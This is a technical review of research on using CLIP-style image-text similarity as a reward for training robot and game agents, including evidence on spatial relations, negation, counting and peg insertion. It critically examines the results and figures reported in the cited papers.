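Suppose two frames of an insertion have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Their rewards can then differ by at most 0.045, whatever the instruction. If the instruction's vector points in a random direction relative to the change between the frames, the rewards would typically differ by about 0.002 in a 512-dimensional space. This is a fifth of the 0.01 that a shadow contributed in the earlier example of a yes-or-no reward.

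An object's position in the image also affects how well the encoder recognises it. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), Chew, Huang and colleagues tested 17 CLIP-type encoders on photographs of a household object beside, under or on top of a piece of furniture. The encoder had to choose the description that named both objects. SigLIP, a later model of the same type, chose correctly for 97.1 per cent of photographs with the smaller object near the centre and 69.6 per cent of the others, even with an input 512 pixels wide. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 62.9 to 31.9 per cent.

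The two groups of photographs differ in more than position, so Chew and colleagues also placed objects of a fixed size in the central or outer cells of a synthetic grid, and the gap persisted. They traced it to the class token, which concentrated on the centre even when other patch vectors contained the object it missed. Drawing red boxes around detected objects raised off-centre accuracy by 40 points for one encoder but lowered it by 10 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Pointing the camera so that the hole is in the middle is probably safer.

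Large objects can also draw CLIP's attention away from small ones. In examples from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP barely located a person in photographs dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus. A robot arm could plausibly draw attention away from a peg in the same way, although these examples contain no robots.

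Pooling can even lose information about which object is where. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, producing 300 sets of four images that differed only in the arrangement. They trained probes, simple classifiers used to detect a particular piece of information in a vector, on the outputs of ten encoders.

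Probes on the pooled vectors distinguished horizontal from vertical arrangements at least 99.8 per cent of the time, but for nine of the ten encoders they could not reliably identify which object was on which side. A calculation on the patch vectors before pooling found the correct arrangement out of four in 81 to 99 per cent of images, so the patch vectors contained this information and it was lost in pooling.

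### Early tests on relations, order and number

*ReCLIP* (2022) tested CLIP on synthetic scenes of coloured shapes, each with two captions, one of which replaced a spatial relation such as "left" with its opposite. The change had little effect on CLIP's scores. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) tested CLIP on photographs of household objects, with four prepositions to choose from. ViT-B/32 chose the right one in 31.0 per cent of cases and the larger ViT-L/14 in 26.1 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and people scored an estimated 100 per cent.

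Winoground, a test from 2022, gives a model two images and a caption for each, with the same words in a different order in the two captions. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes the results as only slightly above chance, but this depends on whether the model is choosing captions or images. According to *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), ViT-L/14 picks the right caption for both images in 28.3 per cent of examples, but the right image for both captions in only 10.5 per cent. Independent guesses would give 25 per cent in either case.

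The lower figure is the closer measure of a reward's task, because a reward compares changing images with a fixed instruction. A model falls below chance here when one image often scores higher with both captions, because something else about the image affects the score more than the order of the words.

Radford and colleagues themselves listed counting among CLIP's weaknesses, and *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) confirmed this with manually constructed images and texts. A robot that has to insert three screws would need to count. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) showed that adding training examples with exact counts can improve CLIP's counting. Such examples are scarce for larger numbers because people tend to write "a group of" or "many".

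*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for visible differences that CLIP misses. It collected pairs of images whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but whose vectors from DINOv2, a vision network trained without text, had a similarity below 0.6. The resulting test for CLIP-type models, MMVP-VLM, has nine categories of 15 image pairs, and a model passes a pair only if it matches both images to the right texts. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 passed 19.3 per cent of the pairs with input images 224 pixels wide and 20.0 per cent at 336 pixels.

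The selection makes the test especially hard for ViT-L/14, because that model produced the similar vectors. The small gain from higher resolution is also weak evidence about whether resolution helps with millimetre-scale differences. Many of the differences in the test are large, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and are already clear without more pixels.

None of these tests involves training an agent, and an agent may not need the distinctions that the similarity misses. When a peg sinks 20 mm into a hole, its visible part shortens by more than four pixels in the 1 m view, and the arm's posture changes. With a fixed camera and a single instruction, either change could raise the reward even if CLIP cannot tell "in" from "beside" across varied photographs. Conversely, a good score on household objects wouldn't guarantee a useful reward for inserting a peg into a tight hole.

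### What captions leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces several of these failures to how people write captions, mentioning only what is useful to the reader. Someone who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because the exact arrangement seldom matters.

They searched LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train OpenCLIP models, for words that express four kinds of information. They checked samples by hand to estimate how often the words described something visible, then tested five sizes of OpenCLIP on choosing the correct caption.

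| Information | Estimated share of captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 25% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 50% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 11.1% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of the captions. Counting is the most common of the four skills and the one OpenCLIP does best, but the counting images originally came from OpenCLIP's training data, which probably helped. In a comparison of 32 models trained on different amounts of data, more computation did not improve performance on spatial relations. A larger collection of ordinary captions still contains few that describe where things are.

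Exact poses are probably even rarer. The text encoder also loses some of the spatial information in a sentence. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured what CLIP's text vector retained from single sentences. For colour, the vector kept 98 per cent of the signal available from the words, but for spatial relations it kept only 52 per cent.

Simulators add another mismatch with the training data. Radford and colleagues warned that CLIP generalises poorly to images truly unlike those it trained on, and images of a rendered robot arm with plain textures may fall into that category. Still, CLIP can encode object details from some rendered images. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a probe on CLIP's vectors for rendered geometric shapes identified the attributes of particular objects with an accuracy of about 0.9 in scenes with two objects,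 but about 0.6 in scenes with many. Clutter may therefore matter as much as the rendering.

### What newer encoders still miss

Newer encoders are better at recognising colours and states, but they still do poorly on left and right, orientation and negation. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* reports that SigLIP 2 averages 35.6 per cent on MMVP-VLM at input widths of 224 and 384 pixels. At 224 pixels, SigLIP 2 correctly matches 80 per cent of the pairs that differ in colour or appearance and 60 per cent of those that differ in state or condition, but only 13.3 per cent for orientation and 6.7 per cent for position. An open or shut drawer is therefore a more promising target than a slightly tilted peg. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that, with 15 pairs per category, a single pair accounts for 6.67 points. Small differences between categories therefore mean little.

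The evidence on left and right is better. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Readout Blindness* that models can partly pass some tests without the right image. On a test of who does what to whom, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice word order, scored 85.1 per cent with the correct images and 62.8 per cent with unrelated ones. On left/right captions balanced to remove this advantage, CLIP, NegCLIP and SigLIP 2 all scored about 50 per cent, which is chance.

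Better wording is unlikely to fix this. On clean photographs of two objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used a probe on the pooled vectors to tell left from right with 77 to 99 per cent accuracy, but similarity with captions stayed at chance for all ten encoders. They searched a million captions for a pair that worked and found one for only one encoder, with a median accuracy of 68 per cent. Comparing images with a goal image might use this information better because it needs no caption, but on cluttered photographs even the probe was at chance.

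Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is the geometry of CLIP's embedding space. They offer a proof that no CLIP-like space can correctly represent the objects in an image together with their positions, their attributes or negation. In one step, they show that the best vector for an image of two objects is a rescaled sum of the two objects' vectors, which is the same in either order.

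That step requires more than recognition does. For recognition, the image only has to score higher with the texts for objects it contains than with those for absent ones, and a vector slightly away from the sum could do this while also encoding the arrangement. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), small CLIP-style models learned to distinguish left from right in one-dimensional synthetic scenes, and applied the distinction to pairs of objects they hadn't seen together in training.

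CLIP-style models also have trouble learning to tell left from right in photographs. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic images and left-right swapped versions of them, which raised accuracy on natural images from 49 per cent to 56 or 57. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 models from scratch on 373,528 photographs. The share of captions stating a true relation ranged up to 100 per cent, but average accuracy across the models stayed at 50 per cent.

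They had more success keeping the existing encoders but using the patch vectors to estimate where each named object is, then comparing the two positions. On 118,287 photographs, this raised accuracy at telling left from right from 51–53 per cent to 81–96 per cent. Li and colleagues also recovered direction by comparing object positions. Both methods need the objects and the relation to be stated explicitly, and neither group tested distances as small as a peg's clearance.

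Negation matters when a yes-or-no reward uses "the peg is not in the hole" as its negative text. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of wording with multiple-choice questions about images. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82 per cent correctly when the right caption described what was present and 3 per cent when it described what was absent. Larger models and newer types, including SigLIP, did no better overall. CLIP may therefore give "the peg is not in the hole" almost the same score as the goal text. "The peg is lying on the table" is a safer negative text, although it covers only one way of failing.

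Generative models do better on some of these tests. In the comparison by Kamath and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 98.3 per cent on the spatial photographs where OpenCLIP scored near chance, but only 56.1 per cent on negation.

Retraining has also made CLIP better at distinguishing small visual differences. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) reports a gain of 14.1 per cent on MMVP-VLM for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, using feedback from an image-generating model. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* used captioned pairs of photographs, taken before and after a small edit, and raised the same encoder's score from 18.5 to 30.4 per cent. For SigLIP 2, the average rose only from 35.6 to 36.3 per cent, or one more correct pair out of 135.

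## Tests of the reward on recorded frames

Scoring images from the task itself tests the reward more directly than matching captions to photographs of household objects. Researchers record or sample states whose progress they know, compute the similarity for each image, and check whether the scores agree with the progress. The test takes little compute because it doesn't involve training an agent. It also separates the quality of the reward from other factors that affect training, such as exploration and the choice of algorithm.

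The main weakness of these tests is the choice of images. They can reveal errors only on the recorded states, and an agent may seek out other states, as the agent trained on the Mirage reward did in its maze. If all the images come from successful episodes, the test also leaves out failures, which the reward should score low.

### Scores along a line of states

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's score against the pole's angle in CartPole and the car's horizontal position in MountainCar. In CartPole, the score was highest when the pole stood upright. The goal text for MountainCar was "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". With that environment's standard plain graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was too irregular to guide an agent well.

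Adding realistic textures to the mountain and the car then produced a well-shaped reward curve when combined with goal-baseline regularization. The regularization uses a second text, "a car in the mountain", to describe the ordinary situation. It moves the image's vector towards the line through the two texts' vectors, which removes differences unrelated to the change from one to the other. When the regularization was stronger, the curve resembled the slope of the hill. Agents later learned the textured version of the task but not the plain one.

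Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP rewards work better when the images look more like photographs. That is plausible given CLIP's training data, but the new textures also made the picture look more like the mountain in the goal text, and the two explanations can't be separated with this experiment.

A curve over one variable also covers few of the possible states. In MountainCar, a car about to reach the top and one about to roll back can be in the same position, so a score computed from a single image is the same for both. In peg insertion, a plot of the score against the depth of a perfectly aligned peg could rise smoothly to full depth even if CLIP gave a tilted, jammed peg a higher score than any point on the curve.

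### Distance to human labels by model size

A single number can't describe a humanoid's posture, so for the kneeling task Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC distance, which measures how much two reward functions differ. They collected images from every checkpoint of one training run, and one of them labelled each image as kneeling or not. An image counted as kneeling only if the robot had both knees on the floor and was keeping its balance.

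Across four CLIP models, the EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and the human labels fell close to log-linearly with model size, so multiplying the size by a given factor lowered the distance by about the same amount each time. The scores of kneeling and non-kneeling images also overlapped less as the models grew. Goal-baseline regularization reduced the EPIC distance for all four models, most for the small ones.

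Four models are a small sample for inferring a trend, and they differ in more than size. The smallest, RN50, is OpenAI's original model, while the other three are OpenCLIP models trained on a larger dataset, LAION-5B, so some of the improvement may come from the data rather than model size.

The labelled images also came from a run that trained the agent on the largest model's reward. Since that reward led to kneeling, many of the images it scored highest probably showed kneeling, which would favour the largest model. Strange poses that only a smaller model would have rewarded may be missing from the sample, which would favour the smaller models. Labelling images from all four models' training runs would have been fairer.

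EPIC distance improved smoothly across the four models, but an agent learned to kneel only with the largest and failed completely with the other three. The distance ranked the models sensibly here but did not show how low it had to be for training to work.

Kneeling changes the outline of the whole body, so the trend may not extend to a peg a few pixels wide. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 models and found that more computation did not improve performance on spatial relations.

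### The score during an expert's episode

In 2024, Fu and colleagues plotted the image-text similarity and the distance between the gripper and the goal over an episode in which an expert policy presses a button from above. The similarity only partly tracked progress on the task. A reward that tracked it fully would rise as the gripper approached the goal.

The curve probably comes from LIV, an image-text model designed for robotics, rather than from CLIP. The paper cites CLIP's formula for it, but a later plot of the same episode labels the original curve LIV, and the main experiments also use LIV. If so, even a robotics model had trouble with a fairly simple movement. After small additional networks were trained on top of the model, the score was generally higher near the goal.

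One episode is enough to show that similarity doesn't always rise with progress, but not to show how often it fails to. *SRPO* (2025) has since reported similar behaviour on other tasks, including placing a cup in a microwave. It plots progress scores based on ImageBind, a general-purpose embedding model, and they fluctuate instead of rising steadily. These are selected examples from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they don't establish a failure rate either.

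A dip in the curve doesn't necessarily stop an agent from learning. Suppose a robot's current view has a similarity of 0.24, the views on the way to the goal have 0.22, and the goal has 0.26. The episode never ends, the robot can stay in any position, and the discount factor is 0.95. Going to the goal earns more than staying put if the low stretch lasts 13 steps or fewer, and less if it lasts 14 or more. Even if the stretch is short enough, the agent has to discover the higher score beyond it. Counting how often the score falls therefore leaves out the depth and length of each fall, which also matter.

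The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes scores from frozen models, including CLIP, as a "semantic prior" rather than a calibrated progress reward. In other words, the score partly indicates which scenes fit the instruction, but a given score doesn't correspond to a specific amount of progress.

### Reward-Zero and its 24 frames

A more recent test includes peg insertion. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, combine similarity to the goal text with a penalty for resembling the start of the episode:

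$$\Phi_t = 0.7\,\cos\big(f(o_t), g(l)\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(f(o_t), f(o_0)\big)$$

Here f(o_t) is the vector for the current image, f(o₀) for the first image and g(l) for the goal text. The encoder is CLIP's ViT-B/32.

The test of this potential used successful episodes of five tasks from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another, inserting a peg from the side, and walking a four-legged robot to a target. The drawer task supplied two episodes and the others one each. Four frames from each episode, at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion, gave 24 frames and 18 steps from one frame to the next. A step counted as correct if the resulting reward exceeded 0.001.

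For comparison, a generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, described each frame in words, and a text encoder measured how similar the description was to the goal text. The model was prompted in three ways. It was told the goal and asked about progress, asked only what was visible, or asked to list completed actions and answer "No actions completed" if in doubt.

| Method | Correct steps | Start-to-finish rise detected | Episodes that rise throughout | Time per frame |
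|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with start penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 5 ms |
| Captions, goal revealed | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, goal hidden | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, completed actions only | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | about 2 s |

Zhang and colleagues present this as a win for CLIP, by 72 to 67 per cent, but the difference is a single step. On each of the other two measures, CLIP ties with one of the caption methods. Its only clear advantage is that it runs about 400 times as fast as they do.

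The caption methods had faults. The generative model sometimes described the peg as "partially inserted" when the peg was lying on the table, and with the third prompt the model gave the fallback answer for every frame. This last result is stronger evidence against the prompt than against captions in general.

The start penalty also makes the CLIP results look better than they are. Let c be the similarity to the goal text and d the similarity to the first image. Since the first image has a similarity of 1 to itself, the potential changes from the start by

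$$\Phi_t - \Phi_0 = 0.7\,(c_t - c_0) + 0.3\,(1 - d_t)$$

If the last frame has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, the penalty term contributes 0.015, which is fifteen times the threshold for a correct step. The test would then record a success even if the similarity to the goal text fell by almost 0.02. Knocking the peg off the table would also make the image less like the first one, so detecting all six rises from start to finish is weak evidence that CLIP recognises the goal.

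The penalty gives the same help on the first of the three steps in each episode. If it was enough to make all six of these steps correct, CLIP got only 7 of the other 12 right, which is close to guessing. Testing the penalty without any goal text would show how much the text adds, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

### Peg insertion and stacking

Peg insertion and cube stacking produced weaker signals than the tasks with large visible changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to image resolution. The peg measures about 2 cm, which is about 7 pixels in CLIP's input and fits inside one of ViT-B/32's patches. At that scale a pixel covers nearly 3 mm, so a 1 mm misalignment is about a third of a pixel.

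They suggest ViT-B/16, whose patches are half as wide. This might help the encoder separate the peg from its surroundings, but the peg would still be 7 pixels long at the same input size.

Even on the easier tasks, the potentials were less reliable than the paper's appendix implies. The appendix describes them as reliably monotonic for drawer opening and the walking robot, which together account for three episodes, but the results list only two of six episodes in which the potential rises throughout.

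The frames also do not test the difficult part of insertion. They are a third of the task apart and all come from a successful episode. None shows a peg caught on the rim or pressed against the wrong side of the hole. A perfect score would show that CLIP can follow the broad stages of an insertion, but not that it can guide the last few millimetres.

### An activation threshold that CLIP can't reach

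Reward-Zero also adds a bonus that is supposed to switch on as the robot nears completion:

$$\text{bonus} = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\Phi_t - 0.7)}} \cdot \big(1 + \max(0,\, \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})\big)$$

The fraction rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the potential reaches 0.7. The CLIP potential reaches 0.7 only when an image has a similarity of 1 to the goal text and 0 to the first image. *CLIPScore* reports in a footnote that image-text similarity for ViT-B/32 usually ranges from about 0 to 0.4, so the potential would be at most 0.28, far below 0.7, even for an image with no resemblance to the first one.

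A more realistic finished frame might have a similarity of 0.3 to the text and 0.9 to the first image. Its potential is −0.06, and the fraction is about 0.0005. With β at its stated default of 0.5, the bonus is about 0.00025, which is effectively zero.

The mismatch probably arose because the paper introduces the threshold with a different potential, which compares a written description of the scene with the goal text. Two sentences about the same scene can have a far higher similarity score than an image and a sentence. Zhang and colleagues then use the CLIP version for training without giving a new threshold or mentioning any rescaling.

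The code may differ from the formulas. In an experiment with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, learning changed noticeably, although a bonus this small should have had almost no effect. The default β in that experiment is 0.1, not 0.5. Zhang and colleagues planned to release the code after peer review, which should show whether it matches the formulas.

The paper's opening summary reports training on both manipulation and locomotion, but the only task named in the training results is robot walking. Over 2 million steps, adding Reward-Zero to hand-written dense rewards produced a higher success rate than the dense rewards alone. The paper argues for CLIP because it is fast enough to use at every step, but by default the program computed Reward-Zero only once every 25 steps. The paper shows no training curves for peg insertion or stacking, so it provides no evidence that the reward helps an agent learn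 either task.

### Altered videos and instructions

Frames from successful episodes can't show whether a reward gives failures low scores. Huang and colleagues created failures by altering matching pairs of videos and instructions from the games Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. They compared the scores of the altered pairs with those of the original pairs and of pairs that had never matched.

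| Alteration | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Play the frames backwards | Low, unless the reversed actions also fulfil the instruction |
| Add "do not" to the instruction | Low |
| Reword the instruction, keeping its meaning | High |
| Join two tasks and swap their order in the video or the text | Low if the order matters |
| Show only the first task, but ask for both | Low |
| Show both tasks, but ask only for the first | Usually high |

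The models gave high scores to pairs that should have scored low, including reversed videos and negated instructions. Huang and colleagues name two faults, state entanglement and composition insensitivity. In state entanglement, a video scores well because its content matches words or objects in the instruction, even though the actions lead to a different state. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but have different results. In composition insensitivity, the score does not fall when steps are missing or out of order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine might collect a reward for picking up the tool.

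These results are more worrying because Huang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the encoders, using about 80,000 pairs for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. The training data included altered pairs of a similar kind as examples of mismatches, but training on them didn't remove the problem. Because the encoders were fine-tuned, the results don't measure zero-shot CLIP.

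Some high scores in the test are correct, however. An agent that completes both tasks when the instruction asks only for the first has usually done what was asked, but Huang and colleagues count this alteration among the pairs that fail the instruction.

They also blame cosine similarity for what may be a fault of the input or the encoder. One of their reward models, Pixl2R, receives only the latest frame, which often can't show the order of earlier actions. The other, ELLM-, receives several frames, but its encoder may discard their order before the comparison. Cosine similarity could use the order if the vectors represented it, and another formula couldn't recover information that the vectors lack.

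A related fault may affect generative models. *TOPReward* (2026) found that the probability of the whole instruction, given the video, worked less well as a reward than asking the model whether the robot had completed the task. The suggested reason is that an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely, even if the robot never peels it as instructed.

Tests on ordinary held-out data can miss these errors. On Crafter, the fine-tuned CLIP version of ELLM- had a precision of 0.98, so only about 2 per cent of the pairs it accepted were wrong. Agents trained with such rewards still did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The precision figure may be unreliable, because the same table gives a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.85. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it should be about 0.98. The entries may be averages over separate batches, or one of them may be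 wrong.

Using X-CLIP, a model trained on video-text pairs, did not help. Its precision was only 0.21 on Crafter and 0.17 on Minigrid. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cartoon-like graphics caused the low precision, so X-CLIP might do better on camera images of a robot.

### Recording real mistakes

A video played backwards can show movements that no robot would make, such as a dropped object rising into the gripper. Recordings of real mistakes avoid this problem. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a collection of 3,156 episodes from a physical robot that handles parcels and scans medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

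Frames marked as mistakes make up less than 2 per cent of the frames with stage labels. A score that missed every mistake could still look accurate on average, so a useful test has to report results on those frames separately. Because all the episodes end in success, the collection contains recoveries but no final failures.

Test results also depend on how researchers measure agreement. Value-order correlation, a common measure for recorded videos, checks whether scores rise in the order of the frames, so a score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect result on a successful episode. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) evaluates models on videos that can start partway through a task and end in failure. It instructs generative models that elapsed time and robot motion don't by themselves establish completion, and that the score can fall when the robot undoes earlier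 progress. A comparable test for insertion would need frames of pegs that slip, jam or come back out, with labels precise enough to distinguish them from pegs that are going in.

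## Training agents on the similarity reward

Published results on training agents with image-text similarity look contradictory. When similarity was the only reward, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, but a simulated robot arm learned none of ten tasks, not even closing a drawer.

### Poses a humanoid could learn

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid using a one-sentence description of each pose and no task reward. Their agents knelt, sat in the lotus position, stood up, raised both arms and did the splits in 100 per cent of test episodes. They put their hands on their hips in 64 per cent of episodes, but never managed to cross their arms or stand on one leg.

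The five successful poses each worked with the first sentence tried. For the failed poses, rewording the sentence and changing the training settings didn't improve the results much. Goal-baseline regularization didn't help either, and higher strengths made the results worse.

Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. Its trouble with crossing its arms and putting its hands on its hips is better evidence of CLIP's limits. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't reliably tell them apart. The robot and the learning algorithm were the same for every pose, so the size of the visible change is a plausible reason for the different results. The visual differences that matter when inserting a peg into a hole are much smaller than a change in the position of a forearm.

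To get these percentages, one of the researchers watched 100 episodes of 100 steps each and estimated how long the robot held the pose, to the nearest quarter of the episode. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. In one figure caption, the threshold is instead more than half, which could change the 64 per cent figure.

All 100 episodes for a pose came from a single policy, the one with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. Choosing this way is fair because it doesn't require knowing which policy is best at the task, but it means a score of 100 per cent describes only the selected run, not how often training works. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is very basic and might be biased, and they published videos so that others could judge.

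### Goals in a simulated house and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues also trained agents with the yes-or-no version of the similarity in place of a task reward. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint, the agent has to find a named object, lift one, or pick one up and put it near another. In AndroidEnv, the agent taps and swipes on an emulated phone to open an app. The easier set of tasks has ten common apps, and the harder set adds fifty less familiar ones. The agent receives its goal as text, and the tests used goals it had not trained on.

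In both environments the true return rose with the CLIP reward, but a gap between the two persisted. Baumli and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in the reward. According to the plot's caption, however, the CLIP reward comes from training and the true return from held-out goals, so the gap may partly reflect the agent's difficulty with unfamiliar goals.

They saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true return never fell while the CLIP reward kept rising. This kind of reward hacking is less likely here because the episode ends the first time the agent receives the reward, so the agent can't stay in a wrongly rewarded state and collect more. It can still learn to end episodes by reaching a state that is wrongly rewarded as a success.

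The goals also require little precision. Opening an app changes most of the phone's screen, and putting one object near another leaves far more room for error than putting a peg into a hole.

### Realistic images and larger encoders

The humanoid's success at kneeling depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. With the standard colours and camera, the agent succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91 per cent. Keeping those colours and replacing the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one, angled slightly downwards, raised it to 100 per cent. Rocamonde and colleagues did not report results for the new camera with the old colours, so its separate effect is unknown. Using real photographs from a physical robot may remove the problem with colours, but someone would still have to find a good position for the camera.

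The choice of encoder had an even larger effect. Agents trained with ViT-bigG-14, then the largest public CLIP model, knelt in every episode, while those trained with the three smaller models never did.

These results come from two training runs per encoder. An encoder that works in half of all runs would fail both a quarter of the time, so one encoder's zero success rate is weak evidence that it doesn't work. Three such encoders would have only a 1 in 64 chance of all failing both runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The training settings may have contributed, though. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned them on the kneeling task, and if they used the largest encoder, the settings may suit it best.

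They also write that only the largest model can learn the poses in their opening figure (raised arms, the lotus position, the splits and kneeling). They report a comparison of encoders only for kneeling.

Baumli and colleagues found that rewards improved more gradually with model size. They tested CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recorded Playhouse episodes and measured precision, the share of rewards that were correct, and recall, the share of successes that were rewarded. Larger models had a better trade-off between precision and recall as the threshold varied. Agents trained with larger models also achieved higher true returns on held-out goals. This experiment used different encoders, tasks and learning algorithms from the humanoid one, so the agreement between the two is good evidence that larger models give better rewards for coarse goals.

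### A robot arm with no other reward

Fu and colleagues tested the same kind of reward on Meta-World MT10, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained five agents per task for a million steps each. With similarity as the only reward, the success rate was 0 per cent on all ten tasks, with or without goal-baseline regularization.

The most telling result is for drawer closing, where agents that received only the sparse task reward learned the task in all five runs. An untrained arm must therefore close the drawer by accident often enough to learn from. An agent trained on similarity probably closed it by accident too, but didn't learn from that reward to keep doing so.

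Fu and colleagues traced the gripper's path on two tasks. In the window-closing task, the arm moved close to the window but didn't touch the handle. In the door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be after opening the door, also without touching the handle, and finished far from the door, which was still shut.

It isn't clear whether these agents also received the task reward. They did according to the figure's caption, but not according to the text. This makes little difference for the door. The agent never opened it during training, so the task reward would have been the same at every step.

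The arm's behaviour at the door makes sense if the encoder responds more to the arm than to the door. Suppose the arm's final position raises the similarity by 0.02 and an open door raises it by another 0.01. The agent can gain the first 0.02 by moving through empty space. To gain the last 0.01, it has to leave that position and receive a lower reward while it finds the handle and pulls it the right way. Small random movements around the final position will rarely open the door.

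Fu and colleagues also compared the scores of an expert, a random policy and a partly trained policy that never completed the task. The expert's scores overlapped heavily with those of the partly trained policy. Some states reached by the partly trained policy scored at least as high as the expert's completed task, so an agent could earn a high reward without completing it.

### A video model on the same benchmark

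Sontakke and colleagues had more success in Meta-World when they scored whole episodes with the video model S3D. They described three tasks in phrases such as "robot pushing red button", and the agents learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button before receiving any task reward.

Agents trained on the video score earned more than double the task returns of agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. GAIL and AIRL were at a disadvantage because they usually need many demonstrations and each had only one, but they had the advantage of receiving the simulator's exact states, while the video score used only pixels.

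Sontakke and colleagues used the true task reward to pick the best policy from each training run. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible on a real robot without a task reward, and that a person would have to monitor progress instead. The results therefore show that training produced a good policy at some point, but not that a user could have identified it from the similarity score.

The video score was also too coarse for some tasks. In harder environments, the arm sometimes approached the object but failed to complete the task. Sontakke and colleagues then trained the agents for two such tasks, pushing a coffee cup and opening a tap, on a demonstration that included the robot's actions. This improved performance by about 200 per cent.

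They also tried CLIP in place of S3D, comparing the text with the last image of each episode, and found no useful signal for training. They suggest this is because a still image lacks information about movement. That can't fully explain the result for a task like closing a drawer, since the last image shows whether the drawer is closed. Scoring once per episode also makes learning harder than scoring every step. It is unclear which model they tested, because the paper says this CLIP model was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and OpenAI did not train CLIP that way.

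Agents also learned from demonstration videos, and in a simulated kitchen one video per task was enough for them to move a kettle, slide a cabinet open and open a hinged cabinet. They copied the style of the demonstrations as well as the results. At the sliding cabinet, the agent copied a wide arc, missed on the first swipe and then corrected itself. At the hinged cabinet, it copied a twirl of the wrist, missed the handle and pushed the door open near the hinge.

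The video score evidently captured the general shape of the movement better than the point of contact. The cabinets still opened when the contact was off, because there was more than one way to open them, but a peg that missed its hole by the same distance would not go in.

Sontakke and colleagues had some success even with videos from other settings: animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. GAIL and AIRL, trained on the same tasks with exact robot states, scored a half to a third as high.

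### Learning from recorded attempts

Similarity scores are easier to use when the agent learns from existing recordings, because the recordings may already contain good attempts. Cui and colleagues first tested whether the scores could identify images of a completed task. They recorded a robot performing five kitchen tasks, such as turning a knob and opening a microwave, and added random noise to its actions to produce both failures and successes.

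Goal images from the same kitchen worked better than internet pictures or drawings. CLIP had a lower error than the two purely visual networks for every kind of goal tested. Overall, the method selected correct images about 14 times as well as random guessing.

Text goals were less successful, and Rocamonde and colleagues describe the earlier results with them as limited. Cosine similarity between the changes in the vectors from start to finish gave the lowest error for image goals, but the straight-line distance between those changes did better for text goals, so the usual cosine reward may not make the best use of CLIP's text vectors.

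Cui and colleagues then used the scores to train policies on recorded attempts. These policies did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, good or bad. For this, the scores only had to be higher for better attempts than for worse ones. That is easier than guiding an untrained arm to its first success, and it doesn't test the reward on new states the agent discovers.

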